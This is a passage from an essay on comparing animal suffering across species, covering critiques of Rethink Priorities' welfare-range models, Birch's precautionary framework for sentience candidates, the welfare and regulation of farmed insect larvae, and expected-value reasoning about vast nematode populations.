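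Grilo fitted the curve to the estimates, so it cannot confirm them and reproduces any errors they contain. It is even less reliable for animals the book does not cover, although people have used it to produce estimates for animals as small as nematodes.

### What Fischer concedes

Brobin, who says he isn't a biologist, thinks many effective altruists trust these numbers too much. He objects, among other things, that Rethink Priorities scored traits only as present or absent. Shrimp and bonobos might both count as social, though bonobos probably have far more complex social lives. Rethink Priorities had already acknowledged this limitation, and said its results could change significantly if reversal learning turned out to have ten levels and shrimp reached only the second. It used binary scores because the literature rarely supports finer ones. Scoring a hen's parental care against a human's,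 for example, would require many controversial assumptions, which would probably favour humans.

Gaps in the literature probably push the estimates the other way. An unknown trait counts as absent, so an untested fish gets the same score as one that failed the test. But the researchers also found few studies showing that an animal lacks a trait, partly because scientists tend to look for abilities they expect to find. Rethink Priorities thinks it might be reasonable to reduce its figures by 25% to 50% for this reason, but not by 90%.

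Brobin also objects that the result depends on the length of the list. He argues that with 5,000 traits instead of 48, humans and other sophisticated animals would probably outscore the rest by more, because they have many more narrow abilities. This is a serious problem for any method based on counting, because the number of traits depends on how finely researchers divide up abilities, which has nothing to do with how much pain an animal feels. The researchers also chose the traits, models, weights and probabilities of sentience partly by judgement, and Brobin expects that other experts would have chosen differently.

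Fischer replied the next day that he agreed with all these limitations. He added that filling the gaps would raise the figures for fish and flies, while scoring traits by degree would lower some figures. Nobody knows where the corrected estimates would end up, he said, but "almost certainly not" at the published numbers, which he had never taken all that seriously. He called the models toy models that no one should trust on their own. He agreed that people should have low confidence in them, but he thinks the same is true of the alternatives.

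According to Fischer, the models make sense only alongside two other commitments. One is a general argument that if hedonism is true, differences between species are likely to be small. Humans can plainly do more than pigs and have a greater variety of feelings, but it isn't clear that this makes their pain more intense. The other is to assume no difference between species unless there is evidence for one.

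Much therefore depends on whether that rule is right, and participants in the forum thread disagree. Some argue that a small brain is good evidence that an animal feels nothing, but poor evidence that it feels only faintly. If the strength of a pain depends on its effects, such as how completely it takes over the animal's attention, a shrimp's pain could be as strong as a person's. Others think pain is more like weight or electric charge, so a smaller brain would naturally have less of it. One of them argues that, on the first view, a human the size of a galaxy would have no more welfare than an ordinary one.

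Another participant objects that not knowing the ratio between two animals' welfare ranges is no reason to assume that it is 1, and might instead be a reason to suspend judgement. This seems right as a matter of evidence. But a funder who suspends judgement still has to choose what to fund, and Fischer's rule at least makes the starting assumption explicit.

### Profiles instead of a ranking

More data on traits might not be enough to compare how much different animals can suffer. Browning (2023), in *Welfare comparisons within and across species*, argues that the same observations always allow more than one conclusion. Suppose one injured animal guards its leg for twice as long as another. It may be in more pain, or it may react more strongly to the same pain. Researchers can't tell which without assuming that the two animals are alike in some respect. That assumption is reasonable for two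 hens, but much less so for a hen and a shrimp.

Birch, Schnell and Clayton question whether there should be a single scale at all. In the 2020 paper that introduced evaluative richness, *Dimensions of Animal Consciousness*, they propose describing each species along five dimensions:

- **perceptual richness**, or how much detail an animal consciously perceives, which can differ between its senses
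- **evaluative richness**, or how finely its good and bad feelings vary
- **unity**, or how far its experiences at one moment belong to a single point of view
- **temporality**, or how far its experience forms a continuous stream, with links to the past and future
- **selfhood**, or how far it is aware of itself as distinct from the world

Each species then has a profile instead of a rank. An octopus might have rich vision but little unity, since its arms contain more neurons than its brain. Asking whether this octopus is more or less conscious than a crow with poorer vision and greater unity makes no more sense than asking whether a tall, light person is bigger than a short, heavy one without defining "bigger".

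A profile separates traits that the trait models add together, such as parental care and learning. It also shows researchers what to test next. But it largely leaves out the intensity of suffering. Only evaluative richness directly concerns good and bad feelings, and it doesn't measure their strength. One participant in the forum thread compares a simple mind to an instrument with very few keys that can each still be struck hard, suggesting that an animal with few kinds of feelings could still feel them intensely.

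A profile also doesn't give a rate for comparing one species' suffering with another's. Choosing between two kinds of housing for hens doesn't require such a rate, but anyone dividing money between hens and shrimp has to assume one, even if they never write it down.

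## Farmed insects and nematodes: deciding without knowing

Governments have to decide how farms may treat insects while biologists still disagree about whether insects feel anything. The main farmed species are the black soldier fly, the yellow mealworm (the larva of a beetle) and the house cricket. Abraham Rowe estimated in 2020 that farms raised 1 to 1.2 trillion insects a year for food and animal feed, with 79 to 94 billion alive on any given day.

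The industry has since disappointed its investors. *Insect protein* (Bambridge-Sutton, 2026) lists high production costs, weak demand and consumers' disgust among the reasons, and notes that several companies have gone out of business, including the French producer Ÿnsect. Future growth may come from feed for farmed animals, fish and pets. Rethink Priorities' *Investments into insect farming* gives a median projection of 221,000 tonnes of dried insects a year in 2030, less than half Rabobank's 2021 forecast. That would still mean killing 3.9 trillion larvae a year, with 293 billion alive at any time. These figures imply that a larva lives for about four weeks and that a tonne contains about 18 million larvae.

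Some companies are still expanding. In October 2026 the Finnish company Volare opened a €15 million factory, according to Tech.eu's *Volare opens €15M 10,000 m² insect protein factory* (2026). FoodBev Media's *Volare opens 5,000-tonne insect protein facility in Finland, raises €7.1m* gives its size as 5,000 tonnes. If that means dried larvae per year, the factory could kill about 88 billion animals a year, more than all the world's chicken farms kill.

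### Rearing, killing and the law

Black soldier fly farms breed the adults in cages, rear the larvae in trays or crates of moist by-products and plant waste, and kill most of the larvae before they become flies. Mealworms grow in stacked trays of bran or similar feed. Crickets live in pens or boxes filled with cardboard egg trays, which give them more surface to sit on.

*the lies of big bug*, a polemic on a forum for effective altruists, describes overcrowded crates, fast-spreading disease and deaths that often take minutes or hours. Crowding may be less of a problem for black soldier fly larvae than for hens, because the larvae also gather in dense masses in the wild, though a packed crate can overheat. The killing methods are more worrying. Birch lists boiling, freezing, freeze-drying, blast drying, hot-water spraying, crushing and shredding. One company called its steaming process humane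 without citing any evidence. A 2013 report for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization suggested freezing or shredding to reduce suffering, but slow freezing may prolong it. Birch thinks shredding may be the best available method, since it destroys the brain quickly.

The law gives farms little reason to choose one method over another:

| Jurisdiction | Rearing | Killing |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | The 1998 directive on farmed animals excludes invertebrates | The 2009 regulation on slaughter covers only vertebrates |
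| England | The Animal Welfare Act 2006 covers only vertebrates | The 2015 rules forbid avoidable pain, distress or suffering, and this part of them includes invertebrates |
| United States (federal law) | The Animal Welfare Act covers only warm-blooded animals, and not those farmed for food | The slaughter law covers cattle, pigs, sheep and similar livestock |

European food law regulates which insects companies may sell and what they may feed them. It has allowed insect protein in feed for farmed fish since 2017 and for pigs and poultry since 2021. In England, the ban on avoidable suffering could in principle apply to an insect farm, but a prosecutor would first have to show that larvae can suffer.

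### How much evidence is enough?

The precautionary principle began in environmental policy. In its 1992 United Nations version, governments should not use a lack of scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious damage. Birch (2017), in *Animal sentience and the precautionary principle*, adapted it to animals with two rules:

- **Evidence.** For the purposes of animal protection law, the animals of an order count as sentient if sound experiments have found at least one credible indicator of sentience in at least one of its species.
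- **Action.** Lawmakers should aim to protect every animal that meets this standard.

Birch chose the taxonomic order, a group such as the octopuses or the flies, as a compromise. Testing every species would take too long, while treating a whole class alike would extend results from crabs to krill. He also wanted lawmakers, once they had enough evidence, to look for the cheapest effective protection without first debating again whether suffering on this scale was worth preventing.

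Insect farming would be easy to decide under these rules. Black soldier flies belong to the same order as fruit flies, and house crickets to the same order as locusts, so a good experiment on one fruit fly species or one cricket species could bring most of the industry under the law.

But a single indicator can be misleading, as the experiments on severed spinal cords showed. *Refining the precautionary framework* (Birch 2017) therefore accepted that the right response to a single indicator may sometimes be urgent research instead of immediate protection.

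### Candidates and priorities

By 2024 Birch had replaced the single standard with two categories. An animal is a *sentience candidate* if the evidence establishes a realistic possibility of sentience that would be irresponsible to ignore, and is rich enough to identify risks to the animal's welfare and design precautions. The animal doesn't have to be more likely sentient than not. An *investigation priority* falls short of this, but further research could plausibly make it a candidate, and people affect it in ways that might then call for precautions. Birch (2025), in *Précis of The Edge of Sentience*, recommends asking which category an animal belongs to, if either, instead of whether it is sentient.

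He counts all adult insects as candidates because they all have a central complex, the structure that Barron and Klein compared to the vertebrate midbrain. He argues that if similar midbrains are a reason to treat all fish as candidates, consistency requires the same for insects. The learning abilities of bees can't justify including all insects, because nobody has tested most insects for them. He admits that other experts could reasonably limit the category to better-studied groups such as bees and fruit flies.

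Larvae are only investigation priorities, because their central complex is not fully developed. Most of the animals that insect farms kill are larvae and fall into this lower category, while the far fewer breeding flies and beetles fall into the higher one. This is a significant retreat from the 2017 rules, which as worded did not distinguish larvae from adults.

It is also unclear at what stage of development sentience might begin. A black soldier fly larva passes through six stages and a mealworm through 9 to 24, and sentience is more likely in the later ones. Killing larvae earlier would reduce the chance that each one is sentient, but a farm would have to kill more of them for the same amount of protein because they would be smaller. Birch and Chittka have begun a project on the welfare needs of crickets and black soldier fly larvae, and LSE's *Invertebrate Sentience* announces a forthcoming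 policy report on insects.

Birch doesn't want farms to benefit from this ignorance. He proposes that any company farming sentience candidates or investigation priorities not yet covered by welfare rules should need a licence, which would require it to follow a code of good practice and accept inspections. If no code existed, the company would pay for one, as drug companies already pay for their products' safety trials, but the licensing body would choose the independent experts who wrote it. Companies might object that a code could cost tens of thousands of pounds and drive them abroad. Birch replies that governments should encourage innovation that doesn't put animals at serious risk.

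### Choosing a proportionate measure

Scientists can classify an animal, but Birch doesn't think they should decide how much inconvenience people must accept for its sake. He would give that decision to a panel of about 150 randomly chosen citizens, who would hear from experts and then put each proposal through four tests. This is how the tests might apply to insect farms:

- **Permissibility in principle.** Is the proposal compatible with human rights and shared values? A ban on slow killing methods would almost certainly pass.
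- **Adequacy.** Does it reduce the risk to an acceptable level or, failing that, by as much as any permissible option can? Leaving the law unchanged would fail unless the panel found the present risk acceptable.
- **Reasonable necessity.** Does it avoid costs beyond those needed for an adequate result? A ban on all insect farming might fail if better rearing and faster killing were enough.
- **Consistency.** Does it fit with how society treats similar risks? Anyone who accepts chicken farming under welfare rules would struggle to justify banning insect farms outright.

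Birch supports a ban on octopus farming. Octopuses are mostly solitary, injure one another when crowded and need individual tanks, so he thinks no profitable farm could treat them well. They also eat other animals, so farming them wouldn't provide a sustainable source of protein.

This procedure is a reasonable way to settle disagreements about values, but it doesn't guarantee insects any protection. The philosopher Peter Carruthers wrote in 2007 that there is nothing wrong with ignoring invertebrates' suffering. He said he would regard the opposite belief as "a serious moral perversion", and suspected that most ordinary people would agree with him. Birch expects they wouldn't, but he would accept a panel's verdict as public policy even if it sided with Carruthers.

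### A declaration and a precedent

Other researchers have also adopted Birch's language. In April 2024 he, Kristin Andrews and Jeff Sebo launched the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness with about 40 initial signatories, and hundreds more researchers have signed since. The declaration states that there is strong scientific support for consciousness in mammals and birds, and at least a realistic possibility of it in all vertebrates and many invertebrates, including insects. It also states that ignoring such a possibility in decisions that affect the animal is irresponsible.

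The declaration is evidence of how much opinion has changed, but it contains no new data. It also concerns consciousness in general rather than sentience, and it doesn't distinguish larvae from adults, so even if it is correct, farmers still wouldn't know whether larvae can suffer.

Andrews, Birch and Sebo followed it with a research proposal, *Evaluating animal consciousness*, in Science in 2025. They recommend studying particular kinds of experience, such as pain, instead of consciousness in general. Researchers would identify behaviour and anatomy that accompany conscious processing in people, then look for similar features in other animals. For farmed insects, the most useful next step would be to run the existing pain experiments on larvae.

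In *Defending and refining the Birch et al. (2021) precautionary framework*, Fischer, Gottlieb and colleagues (2025) defend a more definite standard, under which meeting five of the eight criteria once used for crabs and octopuses is enough to justify precautions. In 1970 the United States extended its Animal Welfare Act to warm-blooded animals, including some birds. By their count, birds met only three of the eight criteria based on the research available in 1969, whereas flies and cockroaches now meet six and insects as a whole meet seven. They argue that anyone who approves of the decision on birds should therefore accept precautions for these insects.

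One could object that birds were always more likely than insects to be sentient, whatever the experiments had shown. Fischer and colleagues answer that this was less obvious in 1970, when behaviourism was influential and many people thought consciousness required language or a neocortex. That is a fair point about scientists, but the legal precedent is weak because the Act left out birds on farms and in laboratories, and the US Department of Agriculture issued no specific standards for the remaining birds until 2023. The comparison therefore supports some concern for insects, but it isn't a precedent for regulating farms.

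The paper also proposes improving the criteria by distinguishing traits that an animal lacks from traits that nobody has looked for, giving better evidence more weight, and using evolutionary relationships to fill gaps. For example, nobody has checked fleas for nociceptors, but every insect studied so far has genes for the relevant receptors, so fleas probably have them too. Fischer and colleagues expect these changes to affect which precautions are justified for insects, but not whether any precautions are justified.

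### Multiplying probability, intensity and number

An alternative is to estimate how much suffering a measure would prevent and compare that with its cost. Sebo set out this expected-value rule in *The Moral Problem of Other Minds* (2018). In a simple form:

expected suffering = number of animals × probability of sentience × intensity if sentient × duration

Suppose a government is considering whether to require farms to replace a slow killing method with instant shredding. The assumptions are:

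- Farms kill 3.9 trillion larvae a year, as Rethink Priorities projects for 2030.
- The chance that the larvae are sentient is 22%, Rethink Priorities' median for black soldier flies.
- If they are sentient, their worst suffering is 6% as intense as a human's. Multiplied by 22%, this gives about 0.013, the welfare range in Rethink Priorities' table.
- The slow method causes one minute of the worst suffering, and shredding causes none.
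- A minute of the worst human suffering is as bad as a minute of full health is good.
- Shredding adds $10 to the cost of each tonne, or about $2.2 million a year.

The expected benefit is 3.9 trillion × 0.22 × 0.06 × 1 minute, or about 51 billion minutes. That is equivalent to 98,000 years of healthy human life, at about $23 each. The next table changes one assumption at a time:

| Assumption changed | Equivalent healthy human years | Cost per year of health |
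|---|---|---|
| None | 98,000 | $23 |
| 1% chance of sentience instead of 22% | 4,500 | $500 |
| Intensity proportional to neuron number, using a fruit fly's 139,000 neurons | 2.6 | $840,000 |

The result depends much more on intensity than on the chance of sentience. Someone who gives larvae only a 1% chance of sentience could still consider shredding a bargain, while someone who accepts the 22% but scales intensity by neuron count would consider it a waste of money. They can use the calculation to identify what they disagree about, but not to decide who is right.

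*Justifying the precautionary principle with expected net-welfare maximization* (Ng 2017) uses this kind of reasoning to support precaution. Birch would show such figures to a citizens' panel but would not base the decision on them alone, because the probabilities and weights contain value judgements that the public should be able to question. In the table, a single disputed assumption changes the result by a factor of nearly 40,000, which is a good reason for his caution.

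### A threshold for being considered at all

Sebo also defends a simpler rule, most fully in *The Moral Circle* (2025), that people should give a being's interests at least some weight if there is a non-negligible chance that it is sentient. In ordinary ethics, people already treat risks this way. A driver who has a one-in-a-thousand chance of hitting a pedestrian should take that into account. In a 2023 paper on AI systems, Sebo and Robert Long used one in a thousand as their threshold for moral consideration.

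Larvae easily pass the threshold for consideration, whether their chance of sentience is 22% or 1%. A government would still need another method to decide how much to spend on their behalf.

Sebo's rule can also include beings that Birch's excludes. Birch requires positive evidence of sentience, not just an inability to rule it out, and he finds none for plants. But someone who gives plants a one-in-a-thousand chance of sentience, perhaps because they take panpsychism seriously, would have to consider them under Sebo's rule. Birch's requirement is harder to satisfy with speculation, but it can exclude an animal because nobody has studied it.

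### Four hundred quintillion worms

Nematodes, or roundworms, are an extreme case for these rules. Johan van den Hoogen and colleagues (2019) estimated that about 4.4 × 10^20 of them live in the top 15 cm of the world's soil, or more than 50 billion per person. The best-studied species, *C. elegans*, has 302 neurons.

Suppose first that moral weight is proportional to neuron number. A nematode with 302 neurons then counts for about 3.5 billionths of a human with 86 billion. If nematodes were certainly sentient, all of them together would count for about 190 times as much as all 8.2 billion people. Even a one-in-190 chance of sentience would therefore make their expected weight equal to humanity's.

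If weight rose with neuron number to the power of 0.188, as in the curve Grilo fitted to the welfare ranges in Fischer's book, each worm would count as about 0.026 of a human. A chance of one in 1.4 billion would then be enough. The curve was never meant as evidence about animals this simple, but any formula that doesn't drastically shrink the weight gives a similar result.

At the average density, nine hectares of soil contain as many nematodes as all the farmed insect larvae that Rethink Priorities projects for 2030. If insect protein replaced some soya and so changed how much land farmers cultivate, the effect on nematodes could outweigh the effect on the larvae. Nobody knows whether nematodes have good lives, bad lives or no experiences, so nobody can say whether more of them would be better or worse.

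One way to avoid this conclusion is to ignore sufficiently small probabilities. In the 18th century the Comte de Buffon suggested ignoring chances below one in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day. The philosopher Bradley Monton (2019) set his cutoff at about one in two quadrillion. Buffon's cutoff would exclude nematodes for anyone who puts their chance of sentience below one in 10,000, while Monton's would probably include them. One objection to cutoffs is that small risks can add up. If 40,000 factories each ignored a one-in-20,000 chance of killing someone, they would kill two people on average. This objection matters less for nematodes, because their nervous systems are so alike that probably either all of them feel something or none do. But the choice of cutoff is still arbitrary, and neither cutoff would exclude nematodes for someone who gives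 them a 1% chance of sentience.

Another response is to refuse to assign a number. Birch thinks nobody can rule out sentience in *C. elegans*, but he classes nematodes only as investigation priorities. Hungry worms take more risks, but probably only because hunger makes them less sensitive to danger, which doesn't require them to compare their options. Without better evidence, Birch would not let speculation about worms determine policy. Even if worms became sentience candidates, a panel might find that no measure to protect them was proportionate. The drawback is that people who refuse to assign a number still plough fields, and in practice they treat the worms as if they counted for nothing.

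Another option is to accept the result. In *The Rebugnant Conclusion* (2023), Sebo considers whether utilitarians must put vast populations of tiny animals ahead of humans. He takes the possibility seriously, but notes that what people should do now depends partly on their limited knowledge of such animals and limited ability to help them. This seems right about nematodes. Someone who accepts the arithmetic has a reason to fund research on them, but no reason yet to want more or fewer of them. Someone deciding about shredding larvae can leave the worms aside, because shredding has no obvious effect on soil.

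### Starting from the assumption that all animals are conscious

In *"All animals are conscious"* (2024), Andrews argues that researchers can find enough markers in the nematode *C. elegans* to raise confidence that it is conscious, although many of them presume it isn't. They can then accept that the worm is conscious, reject those particular markers, or stop using markers to decide which animals are conscious. Andrews chooses the last option because, she argues, deciding which animals are conscious requires a secure theory of consciousness, which nobody has. She proposes that scientists meanwhile adopt the working hypothesis that all animals are conscious and study how their consciousness differs. In her view, research on simple animals could then help to produce the missing theory.

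Birch would dispute Andrews's starting point, because he thinks *C. elegans* clearly meets only the criterion for nociceptors. In 2017 he also rejected a general presumption of sentience, arguing that it would make research almost irrelevant to the law and obstruct medical research on worms and flies. Stauffer (2017), in *Cautions about precautions*, likewise called it extreme. These objections apply to a legal rule, whereas Andrews proposes a hypothesis for scientists. A biologist could assume that larvae are conscious when designing an experiment without thinking that a farm should need a licence. But the assumption is little help to a regulator, because it treats a larva, a sponge and a pig alike until researchers have worked out how their experiences differ.

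### Doing without a line

Walter Veit and Bryce Huebner objected in 2020 to any search for a boundary between sentient animals, which belong to the moral community, and the rest. *Where Does Sentience Begin?* (Veit 2026) restates the argument, which starts from a letter Descartes wrote in 1646. Descartes considered three possibilities: that no animals other than humans are sentient, that some are, and that all are, to a degree that depends on their biological complexity. He rejected the third because it would include oysters and sponges, and the second because any required level of complexity would be arbitrary, so he concluded that only humans are sentient. Hardly anyone now accepts that conclusion, but his objection to arbitrary lines still applies to those who think only some other animals are sentient.

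If sentience comes in degrees, it is a mistake to ask whether a larva becomes sentient at its fifth stage or its sixth. Birch's categories would still be useful, because they sort animals by the strength of the evidence and don't depend on a sharp line in nature. Laws also need boundaries even where danger rises gradually, as it does with driving speed. Veit and Huebner's objection is more useful as a warning against giving full protection to animals just above a boundary and none to those just below it. Requiring licences for both candidates and priorities partly avoids that problem.

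### The cost of precaution

Many people worry more about how far precaution would extend than about where the line falls. Insect farming accounts for only a small share of the insects that people kill. Birch cites an estimate that about 100 trillion insects are on insecticide-treated land in the United States at any one time, more than 300 times the number of larvae projected for the world's insect farms. Driving kills insects too, and snails and spiders are already on Birch's list of investigation priorities. If a realistic possibility of suffering were enough to forbid an activity, people would have to give up much of modern agriculture.

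None of the precautionary proposals goes that far. Birch expects a citizens' panel to reject bans on driving and pesticides as more than is reasonably necessary. He would still like to know which pesticides kill most humanely, but researchers have barely studied this.

Some precautions take very little effort. *INSTAR* (2026), by Thomas White, Eleanor Drinkwater and colleagues, is an 18-item standard for reporting how researchers treat invertebrates. Completing it takes about as much work as writing a methods paragraph. The team surveyed 150 recent papers and found that only 10% reported humane endpoints, the points at which researchers stop an experiment to spare an animal further harm. Even Adamo, who doubts that insects feel pain, takes precautions in her own laboratory.

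Fischer and colleagues suggest that more burdensome measures should require more evidence. On that view, a modest chance that larvae suffer could justify replacing slow freezing with shredding, but banning insecticides would require a much stronger case, including evidence about the effect on harvests.
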